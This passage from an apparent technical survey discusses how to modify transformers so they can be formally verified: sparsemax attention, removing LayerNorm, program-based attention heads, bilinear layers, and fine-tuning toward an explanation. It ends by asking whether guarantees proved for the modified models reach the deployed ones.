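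### Sparsemax in place of softmax

Sparsemax also turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, but it subtracts instead of dividing:

$$w_i = \max(s_i - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give $\tau = -0.1$ and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of exactly 1, 0 and 0, while softmax gives the first position only 0.787.

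Sparsemax weights are linear functions of the scores as long as the same positions receive attention. A proof can therefore split sparsemax into cases, as with ReLU, and represent it exactly within each case. There can be many cases, since ten positions allow 1,023 sets of attended positions.

Sparsemax also makes a hard choice exact. If the top score leads every other score by at least 1, the top position gets all the attention, however many competitors there are. The average step between neighbouring tokens in the Max-of-4 models is 1.236, so with the same scores a sparsemax head would usually attend only to the maximum. (A model trained with sparsemax would learn its own scores, of course.)

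In 2022, *Are Transformers More Robust?* used sparsemax to exactly verify small transformers that warn of lane departures on a motorway. The input describes one second of driving in ten time steps, with 14 features per step, such as speed and distance to the lane centre. The model predicts whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and when. The table gives the accuracy of each version, counting a predicted time as correct if it is within 0.1 seconds.

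| Attention | LayerNorm | Direction, 1 layer | Time, 1 layer | Direction, 2 layers | Time, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Standard | 98.01% | 87.11% | 98.55% | 91.88% |
| Softmax | No division | 97.95% | 87.56% | 98.61% | 91.52% |
| Softmax | None | 98.21% | 88.03% | 98.64% | 91.21% |
| Sparsemax | Standard | 98.01% | 87.24% | 98.50% | 91.49% |
| Sparsemax | No division | 98.31% | 88.46% | 98.52% | 91.39% |
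| Sparsemax | None | 98.34% | 90.38% | 98.54% | 92.31% |

The verified model has one layer. It uses sparsemax attention instead of softmax, and its LayerNorm centres the vector without dividing it by its standard deviation. Neither change noticeably reduces performance on this task.

The verifier translates the whole model into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables sort the attention scores, mark the positions that receive attention and record whether each ReLU input is above or below zero. The products of queries and keys, and of weights and values, remain as quadratic constraints. The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted direction. If it finishes, the answer is exact, because the program contains no relaxation.

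The solver can take a long time to finish. Even with changes allowed in only one of the ten time steps, the program has about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. In a test on five inputs, with networks of only about 1,600 neurons, the solver took 2,367 seconds on average and reached the one-hour limit on at least two inputs. Computing tighter ranges for the attention weights from the score ranges and searching small perturbations before large ones cut the average to 223 seconds.

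The verified transformers were also rather fragile, so a model that is easy to verify may still fail verification. In a comparison on 60 inputs, the transformer tolerated larger changes than a similar-sized MLP on 26 inputs and smaller changes on 32, although the transformer was more accurate. A second test used five networks of each type and 20 inputs per network. All 100 MLP cases withstood every change up to a fixed size, but only 69 of the 100 transformer cases did.

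### Replacing or removing LayerNorm

Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the source of the norm-free quote circuit, first tried to replace LayerNorm with an operation called Signed L1 BandNorm. BandNorm centres the vector and separates its positive and negative entries. If either side's total is too large, BandNorm shrinks that side, and if the total is too small, it raises that side by a limited amount. Then it recombines the two sides, centres the result again and applies a trained gain and bias. BandNorm is piecewise linear, so a solver can handle it without square roots or division.

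Somani no longer recommends BandNorm for larger models, for two reasons. The first is performance. The table compares models about the size of GPT-2 Small by average loss on OpenWebText (a collection of web pages) and perplexity on WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles). Lower is better for both.

| Model | OpenWebText loss | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 3.1340 | 52.98 |
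| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 55.72 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 57.19 |
| BandNorm | 3.3180 | 61.89 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed after training | 3.2056 | 52.51 |

(LeakyReLU is a ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.)

The second reason is that BandNorm has many linear pieces, and the verifier stops without a proof when a perturbation can cross from one piece to another. On a small model with about 8,000 parameters, retrained from a different random seed, this happened for 64 of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks, even when the perturbation was a tenth of the intended size. The search found no wrong answers, so the model may well have been robust, but the method couldn't prove it. A matching model without normalization passed at every perturbation size tested.

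Somani instead recommends training with LayerNorm and removing it afterwards. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and Somani describes the loss in quality across the GPT-2 family as small. The method replaces the standard deviation, which depends on the input, with a fixed number. LayerNorm then becomes a linear map plus a constant, which the next weight matrix can absorb. Somani does this to the 25 LayerNorms one at a time during 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, so that the other weights can adapt.

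Removing layer normalization alone raised the loss by 0.0087. The total increase over the standard design is 0.0716, most of it due to sparsemax. The 0.0087 may slightly understate the effect of the removal, because the norm-free model was trained for 5,000 more steps than the model it came from. Somani makes the same point about the better WikiText result, which comes from a single run.

Removing normalization from a trained model is much easier than training without it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross mentions a similar pattern, in which a network that has lost accuracy because its weights were rounded needs only a tiny fraction of the original training data to recover. He suspects that the hard part of training is finding a good region to start from. If so, it makes sense to train a model in the usual way and make it easier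 to prove things about later.

Two models can behave differently on some inputs even when the average loss rises only slightly from one to the other. An increase of 0.0087 could come from a tiny change everywhere, or from halving the probability of the right token in one case out of 80 and changing nothing else. Only the first would be harmless for a guarantee about rare inputs.

Removing LayerNorm also removes its fixed limit on the length of the vectors, so a proof has to track their size through every layer. The fixed standard deviations in Somani's model range from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so the maps that replace LayerNorm still magnify errors by factors of about 32 to 3.3 before the gain is applied. These factors are much smaller than the worst-case factor of 316, but they are still a serious problem over twelve layers.

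### Replacing attention scores with a program

After Somani removed LayerNorm, his model still contained products of queries and keys with 768 coordinates, which the solver could not handle. He then replaced the scores of selected attention heads with a short program. The program uses the tokens and their positions to select which positions to attend to, for example by searching for a quotation mark. The selection is fixed for a given prompt, so the rest of the head is linear.

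The task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani first looked for a small part of the unmodified network (a circuit) that does this on its own. The best candidate, with 17 connections, was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right used all 144 attention heads. He concluded that it is better to build a circuit that can be verified than to keep looking for one.

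Retraining the whole model after installing the programs restored the right answers, but the model did not need the programs to produce them because it had a backup route. Before any programs were installed, the norm-free model still got 1,256 of 1,280 answers right with the two relevant heads switched off. Somani therefore froze all the other weights and trained only the matrices through which the program heads read and write. The final circuit runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one program head to the logits.

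Somani verified four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 prompts:

- It always chooses the right quotation mark.
- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice.
- Each of its three connections is necessary for some prompts (640 in each case).
- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 per coordinate in the final residual vector.

The whole check took 67 seconds. On OpenWebText, the model's perplexity rose from 24.67 to 25.57.

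This is exact, but it involves hardly any bounding. For each prompt, the verifier evaluates the circuit with fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and Somani acknowledges that running through the prompts is enough to check the answers. Only the last property covers infinitely many cases, and its perturbation enters after all the nonlinear components. The result therefore doesn't show that the changed model would be easy to bound over a large set of inputs.

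The theorem also covers only a circuit, with the rest of the network deleted, from a model whose attention, activations and normalization differ from those of an ordinary language model. The full modified model gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts too, but this was tested rather than proved. The solver found an input outside these prompts on which the circuit fails.

### Bilinear layers

MLPs are harder to replace with a short program. In the AXRP interview, Gross describes their nonlinearities as the hardest part to compress. One option is to remove the activation function from a gated unit, which leaves the product of two linear functions,

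$$g_k = (w_k\cdot x)(u_k\cdot x).$$

A layer of such units is called bilinear. No single unit is easier to bound than before, since it is still a product of two uncertain numbers. The advantage appears when the next matrix adds the units up. If unit $k$ contributes to a logit difference with weight $p_k$, the whole layer contributes

$$\sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot x)(u_k\cdot x) = x^\top B\,x, \qquad B = \tfrac12\sum_k p_k\,(w_k u_k^\top + u_k w_k^\top).$$

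The matrix $B$ has one row and one column per input coordinate, however many units the layer has. All the cancellation between units happens in the computation of $B$, before the proof needs any assumptions about the input.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, and its output is their sum. If $x$ has length 1, each unit lies between 0 and 2, so bounding the units separately only shows that the sum is between 0 and 4. But the sum is $2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, which is always 2.

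The extremes of $x^\top Bx$ over all vectors of length $r$ are $r^2$ times the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $B$, which standard software computes quickly. RMSNorm's outputs have length almost exactly $\sqrt d$ before the gain is applied, so the worst case over the whole sphere is about $d$ times the largest eigenvalue. LayerNorm also requires the coordinates to sum to zero, which only removes one dimension. The proof absorbs the gain into the weights. Biases add linear terms, but the maximum is still efficient to compute.

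Modular addition shows what a proof could gain. With ReLU, the proof by Yip and colleagues loses precision when it compares a sum over neurons with an integral. If the activation were $z^2$, a bilinear unit with two equal factors, no integral would be needed. Let $\phi_j$ be the phase of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, and assume as before that the output phase is twice the input phase. With $\alpha = \frac k2(a+b)$, ordinary trigonometric identities give

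$$\sum_j w_j\cos^2(\alpha+\phi_j)\cos(kc+2\phi_j) = \frac W4\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big) + e,$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights and

$$|e| \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big|\sum_j w_j e^{2i\phi_j}\Big| + \tfrac14\Big|\sum_j w_j e^{4i\phi_j}\Big|.$$

The two sums don't depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, and one pass over the neurons computes both. They are zero if five or more phases are evenly spaced and have equal weights. For uneven phases, they account for excess weight in one place cancelling a shortage in another, an effect that Yip and colleagues could not bound efficiently. This calculation is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it on a trained network.

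The exact formula applies to only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row give a polynomial of degree four, three give degree eight, and eigenvalues no longer give the maximum. Even for a single layer, finding the maximum is hard in general when each coordinate has its own range. The algebra also doesn't determine how much performance a language model would lose by using bilinear layers.

### Training a network to match its explanation

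The changes above replace operations, but one could also keep the architecture and adjust the weights. In the AXRP interview, Gross divides a compact proof into two tasks. The first is to explain why an idealised network gives the right answer, and the second is to bound the distance between that network and the real one. The second task involves tedious matrix calculations, but he found that the same techniques worked for Max-of-K, modular addition and group operations. Fine-tuning could make the second task easier by moving the real network closer to the idealised one.

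Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a paper on this subject, by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, as forthcoming in 2025. A literature search found no published version, so there are no bounds from before and after fine-tuning to compare.

The Max-of-4 models give a rough idea of the possible gain. The recursive bound on the product of the four noise matrices allows an error of 17.2 in score differences. Because the bound is proportional to the size of each matrix, it would fall by a factor of 16, to about 1.1, if fine-tuning halved the entries of all four. That is close to the error of 1.00 from the slower two-factor method, with which the proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.675 instead of 0.316. So a modest reduction in noise might recover most of the lost certified accuracy without lengthening the proof. However, the reduction would also affect some of the other products in the score table,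 and the fine-tuning would have to keep the model accurate.

One can also change the explanation instead of the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* trains crosscoders with a penalty that encourages each MLP neuron to respond mainly to one feature on any given input. This matters because the proof's error term comes from features that act together on the same neuron. Without the penalty, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total at an average neuron. The penalty can raise this share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, or to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

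The penalty also makes individual features more useful. In the middle layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. But the stronger penalty that produced the 80% share halved the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in that layer.

The advantage of this approach is that the theorem is still about the original model, since the proof adds the crosscoder's errors to the bound. But the bound for the full model remains vacuous. In the AXRP interview, Gross expected it to be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset has examples.

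### Does the guarantee reach the deployed model?

When an easy change to a model makes a proof possible, proving the theorem for the changed model and then testing whether the original behaves the same way is no better than testing the original directly. Suppose the two models agree on 10,000 random inputs. With 99% confidence, they disagree on fewer than 0.05% of all inputs. But the same 10,000 inputs could have been used to measure the original model's average accuracy without any proof. Comparing the models doesn't rule out rare failures either, because the sample can miss them.

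The case for changing the model is therefore much stronger when the developer is willing to deploy the changed version. The changes had almost no effect on the small classifiers' performance, and even at GPT-2 scale the loss rose by only about 2%. A developer might well accept that in a system where a proof matters, such as a lane departure warning. The developer of a general-purpose language model seems less likely to accept it, because competitors wouldn't accept the same handicap. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and none of these experiments shows how much the changes would hurt performance in a much larger model.
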